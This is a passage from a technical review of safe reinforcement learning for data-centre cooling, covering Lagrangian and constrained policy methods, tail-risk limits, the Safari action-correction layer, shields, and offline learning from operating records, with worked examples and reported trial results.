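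Wang and colleagues do not explain the result, but it follows from the physics of the hall. In the earlier example, the supply air is at 20 °C and the servers warm it by 8 °C. If the policy explores by cutting the airflow by two-thirds, the rise triples to 24 °C and the hall settles at 44 °C, whether the target is 21 or 25 °C. The lower target only raises the penalty from 1.75 to 2.15, and the policy receives that penalty after the hall has overheated.

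Lowering the target can eventually teach the policy to keep the hall cooler, but it cannot prevent bad trials early in training, because an untrained neural network chooses almost arbitrary actions and needs many scored examples before its choices reflect the reward.

Restricting the actions would work better. With supply air no warmer than 20 °C, a rule that airflow must stay above two-thirds of its normal value would hold this hall at or below 32 °C at full load. But a fixed restriction that is safe at the busiest hour wastes energy when the load is lower. At half load during the night, a third of the normal airflow would meet the same temperature limit, and by the cube law the fans would use about 4% of their normal power instead of 30%.

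### Letting the penalty adjust itself

The Lagrangian method removes the need to guess the weight of the penalty. It starts from the constrained problem described earlier, with an expected reward J_R to maximise and an expected cost J_C to keep within a limit ε, and combines them into one expression:

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − ε).

The policy π should make this expression as large as possible. The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, is the weight of the penalty. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ:

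1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Change the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Add η × (measured cost − ε) to λ, where η is a small step size, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.
4. Return to the first step with the new policy and the new λ.

Suppose the limit is 1, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. If the measured cost in four successive rounds is 6, 4, 2 and 0.5, λ rises to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, then falls to 0.85. The penalty grows while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and shrinks when the cost falls below it.

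Le and colleagues applied this method to a test facility in the tropics that cools its servers with outside air. Their policy chose the airflow, the amount of cooling from a coil and the share of hot return air to mix with the fresh air. It had to limit the temperature and relative humidity of the supply air, and each limit had its own multiplier. The humidity limit was needed because damp air can turn outside pollutants into corrosive pastes and acids.

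Both multipliers started at zero, so the policy began with no penalty. They also changed slowly, because the theory behind the method requires λ to change more slowly than the policy. With the study's step size of 0.001, an average temperature 5 °C above the limit raises λ by only 0.005 per update. At that rate, λ would take 200 updates to rise from 0 to 1, or 200 minutes with the study's one-minute control period. Le and colleagues trained the policy entirely on computer models, so this did not endanger real servers.

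The study then compared the Lagrangian policy with a fixed-penalty policy and a simple rule-based controller in a simulation of about three and a half days. Under most settings, all three kept the average temperature and humidity within their limits. The Lagrangian policy was generally steadier than the fixed-penalty policy, and it used the least cooling power when the limits were looser. Under the strictest pair of limits, 32 °C and 65% humidity, none of the three met the temperature limit, although the Lagrangian policy came closest.

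Those limits applied to averages, and λ was also adjusted based on averages. The multiplier for temperature depended on the average supply temperature over the last 50 control periods. If the air was at 22 °C for 25 minutes and then at 40 °C for 25 minutes, the average would be 31 °C and the multiplier would fall, even though the air had been 8 °C above the limit for half of that time.

Another difficulty is that the multiplier falls once the cost drops below its limit. This weakens the penalty, so the policy can gain reward by moving back towards the limit and past it. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) note in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that training can become unstable because the multiplier is sensitive to the changing balance between reward and constraint. Like fixed penalties, the Lagrangian method therefore imposes only what Su and colleagues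 call soft constraints.

### Limiting each update

Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation in 2017. Instead of waiting for a multiplier to catch up, it applies the cost limit every time the policy changes. Each update looks for a new policy that

maximises predicted reward, subject to predicted cost ≤ ε and difference from the old policy ≤ δ.

The difference measures how much the probabilities of the policy's actions change. It has to be limited because both predictions rely on data from the old policy. If that policy kept the airflow near its normal level, its data are useful for predicting the effect of slightly less air, but of little use for predicting the effect of cutting the airflow by two-thirds. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the predictions to hold. If no policy in that region meets the cost limit, the update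 ignores reward and only reduces cost.

This makes sudden deterioration less likely but does not guarantee safety. If the initial policy is unsafe, small updates can take a long time to correct it. The predictions can also be wrong, because they come from a limited sample of experience. Finally, the limit applies to the expected cost, so meeting it does not rule out a rare but severe failure.

Hao and colleagues tested constrained policy optimisation on a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. It stopped the car in time from all 15 starting positions, but scored 39% worse than the best possible policy on a measure that included braking effort and changes in speed. A Lagrangian policy failed to stop in time from at least one position. Here the limit on each update improved safety but considerably reduced performance.

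### What an average limit can hide

Suppose a simulator runs a trained policy for 1,000 separate days. Each day's cost is the number of degrees by which the hall exceeds 32 °C, added up over 96 control periods. The cost is 0 on 999 days and 500 on the other, for example because the hall is 20 °C too hot for more than six hours. The average cost is 0.5, which is within a limit of 1.

The Lagrangian method would reduce the penalty after these 1,000 days, because the measured cost is below the limit. Smaller samples make this problem worse. If each round of training uses 100 days, about nine rounds in ten contain no disaster, and their measured cost is zero.

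A limit on probability does not rule out this policy either. If 99% of days must stay within the cost limit, the policy passes, since 99.9% of its days have no cost. It would still pass if the one bad day had a cost of 5,000.

A tail-risk limit restricts how bad the worst outcomes can be. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, the average cost of a chosen share of the worst runs, such as the worst 1%. For the 1,000 days, the worst 1% is one day with a cost of 500 and nine with a cost of 0. Their average cost is 50, so the policy fails a limit of 1.

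Limiting the average cost of the worst 1% of days is much stricter than applying the same limit to the average over all days. If each disaster has a cost of 500, a limit of 1 on the overall average allows one disaster every 500 days, or roughly 16 months. The same limit on the worst 1% allows one every 50,000 days, or about 137 years. A training algorithm can use this tail measure as its cost, so that good days do not dilute the penalty.

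A tail limit is only a partial answer, because the worst days have the least data. In the Nanyang experiment's 50 days of learning, the worst 1% amounts to half a day. A simulator can produce thousands of days, but they contain only the failures its designers included. If it never simulates a chiller breaking down in a heatwave, that failure is missing from the tail as well as the average. A tail limit also permits some violations, unlike guarantees that must hold at every step.

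### Guarantees on each policy update

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests these methods on problems closer to those of a data centre. Ramanujam and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning involve robots. Theirs has nine problems from planning, scheduling and energy, including when to switch generators on and how to charge batteries on a grid. Such problems combine on/off choices with continuous ones, as a data centre does when it schedules jobs and sets power limits. In their tests, existing algorithms handled some of the problems, but others exposed fundamental limitations.

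Hao and colleagues instead strengthen the guarantee on each update. They first define a measure of future risk between 0 and 1, which is zero only if the policy will never violate a limit from the current state onwards. Its simplest form is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the risk is about 0.37 when a violation is 100 steps away and 0.90 when it is ten steps away. The policy can therefore learn from violations that are still many steps away.

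Each update then has to raise the reward and lower this risk, and these aims often conflict. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, and the reward rises fastest in the direction (1, 0) while the risk falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). Adding them gives (0, 1), which lowers the risk but does not raise the reward. Hao and colleagues remove from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The weighted sum of these is about (0.29, 0.71), and a small step in that direction improves both reward and risk. When the two original directions are almost exactly opposite, the algorithm only lowers the risk.

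They prove that every such conflicting update increases the expected reward and reduces the risk, provided that the step is small enough and the two directions are exact. Under a further assumption about how steeply the risk falls, the policy comes close to the lowest achievable risk after a finite number of updates. This is a stronger guarantee than a multiplier provides, since a multiplier may overshoot. In practice, an algorithm has to estimate both directions from samples. The proof also assumes that the same state and action always lead to the same next state, whereas in a data centre the workload and weather can change unpredictably.

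The experiments used four simulated robots that had to reach goals safely. In the last tenth of training, violation rates ranged from 0.3% to 4.9% for the new method, from 4.8% to 50.2% for constrained policy optimisation and from 3.3% to 48.5% for a Lagrangian method. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the other two are designed to limit average cost, which they can do despite frequent violations. The new method lost some reward on one task.

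Neither the proof nor the experiments bound the number of violations during learning. The algorithm still collects its data by running the current policy, even early in training when that policy has learned very little. The theorem guarantees only that each conflicting update lowers the risk, which may start out unacceptably high. A cooling policy that overheats the hall in one control period out of five could improve with every update and still overheat it in one out of ten several weeks later.

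## Correcting unsafe cooling actions before they are carried out

Action correction checks each action a policy proposes before the plant carries it out. A model predicts the action's result, and if that result would break a limit, the check substitutes a permitted action. Penalties and cautious updates, by contrast, change what the policy learns but still let the plant carry out every action it chooses. If the model is accurate enough, action correction can protect the equipment from the start of learning, when the policy is at its worst.

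### Finding the nearest safe action

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest permitted one, which preserves as much as possible of the policy's choice. To predict the result of an action, it can use the heat balance given earlier, whose constant k is one divided by the specific heat of air:

zone temperature = supply temperature + IT heat ÷ (specific heat × airflow).

The 32 °C limit applies to the zone, which is the hot part of the hall. Suppose the servers give off 1,000 kW and the policy's proposed action would supply 100 kg of air per second at 24 °C. The specific heat of air is about 1.005 kJ per kilogram per degree, so the air would warm by 1,000 ÷ (1.005 × 100), or about 10 °C. The zone would reach about 34 °C, two degrees above the limit.

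The check could raise the airflow to about 124 kg/s, lower the supply temperature to about 22 °C, or change both by less. Which action is nearest depends on how the designer scales the two variables. The table shows the action with the smallest sum of squared changes for each of three choices of scale.

| One unit of change is | Supply temperature | Airflow | Extra fan power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C or 1 kg/s | 22.1 °C | 100.2 kg/s | 1% |
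| 1% of a 9 °C range or of a 100 kg/s range | 23.0 °C | 110.3 kg/s | 34% |
| 1 °C or 1 tonne/s | 24.0 °C | 124.4 kg/s | 92% |

All three actions hold the zone at 32 °C. Measuring the airflow in tonnes instead of kilograms shifts almost the whole correction from the supply temperature to the fans, which then draw nearly twice the power. Supplying colder air also makes the chiller use more power. A designer could avoid this dependence on units by measuring each change by the extra power it requires, so that the nearest safe action is also the one that adds the least power.

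### How Safari works

Safari, the safety layer from Wang and colleagues, trains the policy to imitate the data centre's conventional controller before the policy controls anything. It uses the records that data centres usually keep of what that controller did and how the hall responded, and minimises the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. In simulation, the reward of policies trained this way levelled off after about 50 days of further learning, compared with about 400 days for policies that started from scratch. The pretrained policies also caused fewer violations, because at first they behaved much like the conventional controller.

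Imitation does not restrain the policy once it starts exploring, so Safari also checks every action:

1. The policy proposes a supply temperature and an airflow.
2. A thermal model predicts the zone temperature for the coming control period.
3. If the prediction is within the limit, the plant carries out the proposal unchanged.
4. Otherwise, Safari searches for the smallest change that brings the prediction within the limit.

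The search minimises the sum of squared changes in °C and kg/s, with no weighting, as in the first row of the table. How it divides the correction between supply temperature and airflow therefore depends on the size of the hall. In a hall with 1,000 kW of heat and 100 kg/s of airflow, an extra 1 kg/s cools the zone by only 0.1 °C, so nearly all of the correction is made to the supply temperature. With 100 kW and 10 kg/s, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' simulated hall, an extra 1 kg/s cools the zone by about 1 °C, and the correction is split almost evenly.

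Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, first presented the method for a single hall with evenly mixed air. For such halls, Safari has three versions, which differ in their thermal model. Safari-1 uses the heat balance above and assumes that the hall settles by the end of each control period. Safari-2 follows the temperature through the period, using

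mass of air × warming rate = airflow × (supply temperature − zone temperature) + IT heat ÷ specific heat.

It solves this equation for a grid of possible actions, which takes at most 0.2 seconds, and compares the average temperature over the period with the limit. Both versions assume constant IT power within the period, whereas Safari-3 assumes that IT power will rise at the fastest rate recorded from the same starting level.

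### Uneven temperatures

Engineers can find hot spots that don't show up in an average temperature by using computational fluid dynamics, which divides the air into small cells and calculates the flow of air and heat between them. Wang and colleagues simulated a hall of 299 servers with 396,032 cells, far too many to recalculate for every candidate action.

Safari-4 therefore uses a reduced-order model, which describes the temperatures in the hall as

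average temperature field + a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns.

Wang and colleagues extracted five temperature patterns from 96 detailed simulations. One pattern might, for example, have a warm end and a cool end. The model only has to calculate five weights, one for each pattern, from the cooling settings, the IT power and the airflow through the servers. They tried calculating the weights with a linear formula and with a small neural network. On 36 further simulations, the average error was 0.54 °C for the linear formula and 0.46 °C for the neural network. The linear formula predicted cold-aisle temperatures better, and the neural network predicted hot-aisle temperatures better.

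This approach needs no dangerous trials in the real hall, because all the training data come from simulation. But any mistake in the detailed simulation passes into the faster model. The experiment also used an unusual limit, which allowed exhaust air to be at most 20 °C warmer than supply air, so supply air at 30 °C and exhaust air at 50 °C would meet it.

### Why a neural network needs dangerous data

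A designer could replace the heat balance with a neural network and fit it to the same safe records. Wang and colleagues tried this with a long short-term memory network, a neural network for sequences, using data from the previous 20 control periods. Its average error was below 0.5 °C when they trained it on data from random actions, including unsafe ones, but it predicted unsafe states poorly when they trained it only on the conventional controller's records. Varying the data with random actions from a roughly safe range did not solve the problem.

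The conventional controller kept the zone near its target by adjusting only the supply temperature, so its records contain little information about what happens when the airflow changes or the hall overheats. A neural network can fit these records well and still be badly wrong at half the normal airflow. The heat-balance equation has only one number to fit, which is in effect the specific heat of the air. If the records show that 1,000 kW warms 100 kg/s of air by 10 °C, the equation predicts a rise of 20 °C at 50 kg/s, even if the airflow has never been that low. Safari-2's model, fitted only to safe records, had an average error below 0.9 °C on random test actions, including unsafe ones.

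A linear model also extrapolates badly. Su and colleagues describe a common safety layer that treats each limit as a linear function of the action and assumes that at most one limit is violated at a time. These assumptions reduce the correction to a short formula, but the linear one is inaccurate for airflow because the temperature rise is inversely proportional to it. In the 1,000 kW hall, a tangent to the true curve at 100 kg/s gives a rise of 13.9 °C at 60 kg/s, while the real rise is 16.6 °C. With supply air at 18 °C, the safety layer would calculate a zone temperature of 31.9 °C and allow the action, but the zone would reach 34.6 °C.

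### What Safari achieved in simulation

Wang and colleagues compared these methods at two simulated sites over 50 days of learning, using their simple daily workload and Singapore's weather. One site used chilled water, and the other used direct expansion, in which refrigerant cools the air without a water loop. Counts marked "about" are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Method | Violations with chilled water | A quarter of violations exceeded the limit by more than (chilled water) | The same measure (direct expansion) |
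|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | about 500 | 14.5 °C | 9.1 °C |
| Linear projection | about 500 | 2.3 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Safari-1 | about 450 | 1.5 °C | 2.4 °C |
| Safari-2 | 5 | 0.8 °C | 1.0 °C |

Linear projection and Safari-1 made violations much smaller but hardly less frequent. With direct-expansion cooling, Safari-1 caused about 1.4 times as many violations as reward shaping. This is probably because the smallest sufficient correction puts the predicted temperature exactly at the limit, so underestimating the temperature by even 0.1 °C causes a violation. Safari-2 largely avoided this because its model was more accurate.

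A designer can add a margin by setting the check's target to 31 °C instead of 32 °C. In the 1,000 kW hall with supply air at 24 °C, this requires 142 kg/s of air instead of 124, and about 49% more fan power. A more accurate thermal model allows a smaller margin, so it saves energy as well as preventing violations.

The next table gives the savings in total power for each site.

| Simulated site | Version | Total power saved | Fewer violations than reward shaping |
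|---|---|---|---|
| Chilled water, Singapore | Safari-2 | 26.4% | 99% |
| Chilled water, Chicago | Safari-2 | 22.7% | – |
| Direct expansion, Singapore | Safari-2 | 26.5% | 94.5% |
| Chilled water, recorded workload | Safari-2 | 26.6% | 98.8% (42 remained) |
| Chilled water, recorded workload | Safari-3 | 25.7% | 99.5% (18 remained) |
| Two halls, chilled water | Safari-1 and Safari-2 | 18% to 19% | – |
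| One hall with uneven temperatures | Safari-4 | about 14% | – |

The recorded workload changed every minute, which broke the assumption of constant IT power. Safari-3 allowed for such changes and cut the remaining violations from 42 to 18, but used about 1% more power than Safari-2. It used 3.4% more power than the unprotected policy, a small increase for avoiding nearly all of that policy's 3,446 violations. Half of Safari-3's 18 violations were smaller than 0.34 °C.

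In the two-hall test, one policy controlled both halls, which had different target temperatures, and it kept each hall's temperature less steady than a policy controlling only one hall. Safari-4's saving is relative to a PID controller, while the others are relative to the simulator's built-in controller. A policy without correction saved 15.2% in the same hall, so correction again reduced the saving only slightly. The linear version of Safari-4 allowed a few violations, mostly under 1 °C, and the neural-network version allowed almost none.

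These encouraging results all come from simulation, and the recorded workload was only six days long. Wang and colleagues used four of those days to find the fastest rises in IT power and repeated the other two for the test, so Safari-3 faced little variety. Savings on a real site may be much smaller. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports energy savings of up to 4.09% on a real data-centre cooling system, with no breach of its service agreement. The DCVerse platform evaluates policies in a simulation that it keeps updating with live data. The site and the comparison differ from Wang and colleagues', but the gap is a reason not to budget for 25% savings.

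### Why one safe step is not enough

Projection, as described so far, checks the limit only one control period ahead. An action can pass that check and still lead to a state from which every available action breaks the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *RECREG* that the same problem arises in safe reinforcement learning generally, where a state that is not yet unsafe may already have a high and unavoidable risk of becoming so.

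Suppose a hall warms by 1.5 °C per control period with one chiller running. A second chiller would cool it, but takes a full period to start. At 30 °C, the policy's proposed action is to wait. This passes a one-step check because the hall would reach 31.5 °C, which is within the limit. In the next period, the hall exceeds the limit, reaching 33 °C whether or not the policy starts the second chiller.

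A shield prevents unsafe cooling actions by working backwards from the unsafe states. It first marks every state above 32 °C as unsafe. It then marks states above 30.5 °C with the second chiller off, because they lead to an unsafe state whatever the policy does. The shield therefore lets the policy wait only up to 29 °C, since from there the hall warms to 30.5 °C at most. At 30 °C, it makes the policy start the chiller.

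Su and colleagues explain that designers calculate a shield in advance from the safety requirements and a simplified model of the plant. The shield then only looks up which actions are permitted while the plant runs. This works well with few states and actions, as when a scheduler must not overload a circuit. Su and colleagues also cite a shield for air-conditioning units in computer rooms, which combines a prediction model with a second model that corrects unsafe actions. The main difficulty is obtaining a model that covers everything that can make a state unsafe.

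### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly the plant may approach a limit. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, such as h = 32 − zone temperature. The check then requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.25 and the zone is at 30 °C, h is 2 and may fall to 1.5, so the zone may warm to 30.5 °C. In the next two periods it may warm to about 30.9 and 31.2 °C, and it never quite reaches 32 °C. A one-step projection would allow it to reach 32 °C at once.

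This slower approach gives cooling equipment time to respond, but it guarantees safety only if some available action meets the condition in every state the plant can reach. In the hall with the slow second chiller, the zone warms by 1.5 °C whatever the policy does, so at 30 °C no action meets the condition. The designer would need an h that also accounts for the chiller's start-up time.

Su and colleagues use "barrier function" for a weaker method that adds a logarithmic term to the training objective. The term falls steeply as the policy approaches a limit. This changes what the policy learns but does not block any actions, and they class it as a soft constraint.

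A Lyapunov function measures how far the plant is from a desired state, and an action passes the check only if it reduces that distance. If the target is 25 °C, the function could be V = (zone temperature − 25)². At 31 °C, V is 36. An action that cools the zone to 29 °C passes because it lowers V to 16. One that warms the zone to 32 °C fails because it raises V to 49, even though 32 °C is within the limit. If V never rises above 49, the zone stays between 18 and 32 °C.

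Lyapunov methods suit problems in which the plant should return to a stable state after a disturbance. Su and colleagues give voltage and frequency control as examples, but warn that a suitable Lyapunov function V is hard to find when the plant's behaviour is unknown or several limits apply at once. Data-centre workloads add another problem, because a sudden rise in IT power can increase V even if the policy chooses the best possible action.

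### Robust and recovery-based shields

Ordinary shields require the probability of each outcome to be known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a range estimated from data, and its shield calculates risk using the worst probabilities within those ranges. The shield gives the policy a budget for the probability of ever violating a limit, and permits an action only if the worst-case expected risk afterwards fits within the remaining budget.

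More data makes the shield less restrictive. Suppose the risk budget is 1%, and an action sometimes leads to a state with a 5% risk of a later violation and otherwise to a state with no risk. If the action led to the risky state in 1 of 10 samples, the true probability of reaching that state could be as high as 44.5% at 95% confidence. The worst-case risk is then 2.2%, so the shield blocks the action. If the action led to the risky state in 100 of 1,000 samples, the upper bound is 12% and the worst-case risk is 0.6%, so the shield permits it.

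Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a policy that obeys the shield always has another permitted action available. The proof covers violations during and after learning, provided the true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges. In their tests, the robust shields met the required safety level, while shields that used the best estimate of each probability often fell short when data were scarce. With very little data, however, the ranges could be so wide that no robust shield existed.

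Goodall and Belardinelli train two policies, one to earn reward and a backup to avoid violations. Their method, RECREG, carries out the first policy's action only if the backup policy could keep the risk low afterwards; otherwise, the backup policy acts. The designer divides the total permitted risk among the time steps. For example, a 1% risk per day, spread evenly over 96 control periods, allows about 0.01% in each.

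If the learning algorithm credits a dangerous action with the result of the corrected action that replaced it, the policy may keep proposing the dangerous one because the outcome was good. To prevent this, RECREG gives every rejected action a value of zero, which discourages the policy from proposing it again.

Neither method's published tests include a data centre. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a media-streaming problem, a grid of coloured squares and a version of Pacman. RECREG's tests included small problems of this kind, the Atari game Seaquest and simulated robots. RECREG met its safety target in almost all of the small problems, and most of its failures to meet it were in the larger ones.

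Collecting enough data would be a serious obstacle in a data hall. Suppose a designer divides zone temperature into 50 bands and IT power and outdoor temperature into 20 each, and allows 100 cooling actions. That gives two million combinations of state and action. Sampling each one ten times would take about 570 years at one sample every 15 minutes, and many of the combinations would be dangerous to try. The data would therefore have to come from a simulator, and the guarantee would apply to the simulator rather than the real hall.

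### When the assumptions fail

Safari-1 assumes that the temperature settles within each control period, and Wang and colleagues attribute its poorer results with direct expansion cooling to this assumption. The settling time depends on the hall's heat capacity. With a heat capacity of 100 MJ per °C and an airflow of 100 kg/s, the temperature moves about 60% of the way to its settled value in 15 minutes. If a corrected action would eventually cool a zone from 36 °C to 32 °C, the zone is still at 33.6 °C when a 15-minute period ends. If only the air stored heat, the same hall would settle within a few minutes. Cooling equipment also takes time to reach its setpoints.

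Assuming that the load stays constant is riskier. Suppose the check sets the airflow so that 500 kW warms the air by 8 °C, from 24 °C to exactly 32 °C. If a large job then doubles IT power, the rise doubles and the zone warms towards 40 °C. Safari-3 guards against this only if the records contain a rise that steep. New servers or a new type of job can cause a steeper rise than any in the records.

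Sensor errors affect both the fitted model and its predictions. A power meter that has always read 5% low does little harm, because the fitted specific heat compensates for the error. A zone temperature sensor that has always read 3 °C low does more harm. In the 1,000 kW hall, it would show a rise of 7 °C instead of 10 °C. With supply air at 24 °C, the fitted model would then calculate that 87 kg/s was sufficient, and the zone would reach about 35.4 °C while the sensor showed roughly 32 °C. Neither the policy nor the safety layer would detect the error, since both rely on the same reading.

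Finally, the plant may lack the capacity to carry out the correction. On a hot afternoon, the chiller might supply air no colder than 24 °C and the fans might deliver at most 110 kg/s. The zone would then reach 33 °C even at full cooling, so projection would have no safe action to find. If the check omits the chiller's limit, it may request air at 22 °C and wrongly predict that the hall will stay safe. More cooling can also exceed the site's power limit, which a temperature-only check would miss. Wang and colleagues' simulations did not include sensor faults or a shortage of cooling capacity.

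As a last safeguard, an operator could build a duct that carries cold air straight to a hot zone from a standby cooling unit, which many halls have. A monitor would check the zone's temperature every second and start the unit when it came close to the limit.

The controller can also give up control when no safe action remains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live cooling trials in two commercial buildings where the learned controller recommended setpoints and, when it had no safe action left, returned control to the existing operating rules. The controller could guarantee that its actions stayed within limits, but could only predict whether future sensor readings would. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues likewise conclude that projection gives no hard guarantee without a fallback. In a power-grid example they cite, projection still left a voltage violation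 of about 1% of the nominal value.

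## Learning and testing away from the live plant

Action correction lets an untrained policy control the plant as long as a model checks its choices. A more cautious approach is to finish most or all of the learning before the policy controls anything. Meta (2022) warned that a single miscalculation during an experiment on a live data centre could cause a loss of power. A policy can instead learn from a site's operating records, from a few hours of small experiments, or in a simulator. Each source has different gaps, and a trial on the real plant is still needed to find out how much they matter.

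### Learning from operating records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records, without any new trials. Each record contains a state s, the action a that the existing controller took, the reward r and the next state s′. As before, a neural network, here written Q(s, a), estimates the long-term reward. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the policy's next action.

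π(s′) may be an action that the old controller never took in that state, so the network's estimate for it may be badly wrong. Suppose twenty untried airflow settings are equally good, and their estimates are correct on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The policy chooses the setting with the highest estimate, which is about 9 too high on average. Offline, the policy can't discover the mistake by trying the setting on the plant, so the error remains, and with a γ of 0.99, training passes 99% of it back to the previous state.

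Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build on a method that Fujimoto and Gu published in 2021, which chooses the policy that maximises the average of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

The second term, the regulariser, penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. The weight λ equals α divided by the average absolute value of Q, so α sets the balance between maximising Q and staying close to the recorded actions, whatever the units of the reward.

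Suppose the records show a fan at 80% of full speed, and the estimated value rises by 0.4% of its average size for every 10 percentage points that the fan slows. The best compromise is a fan speed of 75% with α at 2.5, or 60% with α at 10. Zhan and colleagues tuned α between these two values and found that raising it within a reasonable range could save more energy. By the cube law, the fan would use 18% less power at 75% and 58% less at 60%, but only if the estimated value is accurate that far from the recorded speed.

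The regulariser measures distance from past actions, not from a temperature limit, so slowing a fan from 80% to 75% incurs the same penalty on a cool night as on the hottest afternoon. The policy copies the old controller if the regulariser is too strong, as Safari's policy does in its imitation stage, and the false estimates return if it is too weak.

### The method of Zhan and colleagues

The method was designed for a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing website. Its developers had 20 months of records for one server room and 15 months for another, sampled every five minutes. This gave them 140,000 to 180,000 samples per room, far fewer than the million that standard offline benchmarks often use for simpler tasks. The records also covered a narrow range of actions, because PID controllers had run the cooling units throughout and operators seldom changed the setpoints.

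Zhan and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They described the state of a room with about 80 numbers, including aisle temperatures, water temperatures and server power. An action is a fan speed and a water-valve opening for each cooling unit, or 22 numbers for 11 units.
2. They calculated a reward for every record, subtracting penalties for fan power, valve opening and high air temperatures.
3. They trained a model of how heat moves through the room.
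4. They trained the value estimate Q on that model's compressed description of states and actions.
5. They trained the policy with the regulariser above and a second one based on physics.
6. They compared the resulting policies offline, inspected their proposed actions and connected the best to the cooling units.

The temperature penalty in step 2 is ln(1 + e^(T − limit)) for each cold-aisle sensor. It is about 0.01 when the air is five degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 5.01 five degrees above it. The penalty starts to rise shortly before the limit and then grows by about one per degree.

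The model in step 3 is a graph neural network, which represents sensors and cooling units as points and links those that affect each other. The prediction for a sensor therefore depends mainly on its neighbours and the nearest cooling units. The model also has to satisfy a condition called time-reversal symmetry. One part predicts the change from the present state to the next, another predicts the change back, and training penalises any mismatch. If the forward prediction is a rise of 0.5 °C, the backward one should be a fall of 0.5 °C. Requiring the two predictions to be consistent makes it harder for the model to fit accidental patterns in a small data set. The condition does not assume that heat in a server room can flow backwards.

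The same mismatch serves as the second regulariser in step 5. If the forward and backward predictions for an action disagree, the model is probably unreliable for that action, so the regulariser penalises the policy for choosing it. This lets the policy choose actions further from those in the records as long as the physics still looks consistent. In tests, removing either the graph structure or the symmetry condition increased the model's prediction errors.

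The live system also smooths the policy's commands by averaging each one with the previous four. This prevents abrupt changes but slows the response to an emergency. If the policy raises a fan's setting from 50% to 100%, the fan first goes to 60% and reaches full speed only after another 20 minutes.

### The test bed and the production trial

Zhan and colleagues built a test bed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where breaking a limit would not affect customers. They set a strict limit of 22 °C for the cold aisle and ran each of several controllers for six hours at low, medium and high load. Their own policy was the most efficient at every load and never exceeded the limit. Conservative Q-learning was among the controllers that saved energy but exceeded the limit, even though this offline method deliberately lowers the estimated value of untried actions.

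The test bed was easier than the real site in one respect, because its records covered a wider range of loads and settings. The production trial ran at intervals from January to December 2024, for more than 2,000 hours in total. The data centre's operator let the policy control four cooling units in each room at first, then six, and finally all of them. The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

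| Control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, 14 daytime hours in May | 4.3% to 4.4% | 6.0% |
| Policy on 4 units, three days in May | 3.6% to 3.7% | 5.2% |
| Policy on 6 units, six days in September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Policy on all units, autumn | 3.4% (24 hours) | 4.9% (55 hours) |

The reported saving of 14% to 21% comes from these figures. It covers only the room's cooling units, not the chillers and pumps that supply their water, and equals only about 1% of the servers' energy. When the policy took over all the units, the water temperature and pump speed stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the policy did not simply shift the work to the rest of the plant.

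The comparison of autumn runs with 14 hours in May is weak because the season and time of day also differed. In a better comparison, the policy controlled four units in Room B for 14 days in June, and the PID controllers ran them for the next 14 days. The policy used less cooling energy at every server load, and its advantage grew with load. The relevant cold aisles stayed below their 25 °C limit in both periods.

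Zhan and colleagues report no violations of safety or operating limits throughout the trial. But for much of the trial, PID controllers still ran most of the cooling units and could have compensated for the policy's mistakes. The method also uses penalties to limit temperature, and its developers acknowledge that these may not ensure safety under some special conditions.

### Small experiments on the plant

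Old records can be a poor guide even when they are plentiful. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google compared a model trained on a week of PID records with one trained on three hours of deliberate experiments. Although the PID records contained 56 times as much data, the controller that used the experimental data kept closer to its targets and cost about 7% less to run under matched conditions.

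The likely reason is that the PID controllers held the air leaving each cooling unit at a fixed difference from the water entering it. If the difference is 2 °C, for example, the air leaves at 22 °C when the water is at 20 °C, and at 23 °C when the water is at 21 °C. A model can then predict the air temperature perfectly from the water temperature alone and give the fans no weight. A policy based on that model could slow the fans because the model predicts no change in temperature. Offline reinforcement learning carries the same risk, and Zhan and colleagues' physics-based model is one attempt to reduce it.

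The experiments at Google changed every fan speed and valve opening by a small random amount every 30 seconds:

next setting = present setting + random change,

with a maximum size for each change. Each setting also had to stay within a range that past operation suggested was safe. Even so, a low fan speed that was safe while the neighbouring fans ran fast may be unsafe if they all slow down, although independent random changes rarely produce that combination.

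Lazic and colleagues then fitted a linear model to the results to predict temperatures and air pressures from the last five steps, or two and a half minutes, of data. The controller used model-predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions with a model, carries out the first and then plans again. Each plan minimised a weighted sum of squared deviations from the targets and a penalty for fan and valve use. Replanning every 30 seconds limited the harm from model errors.

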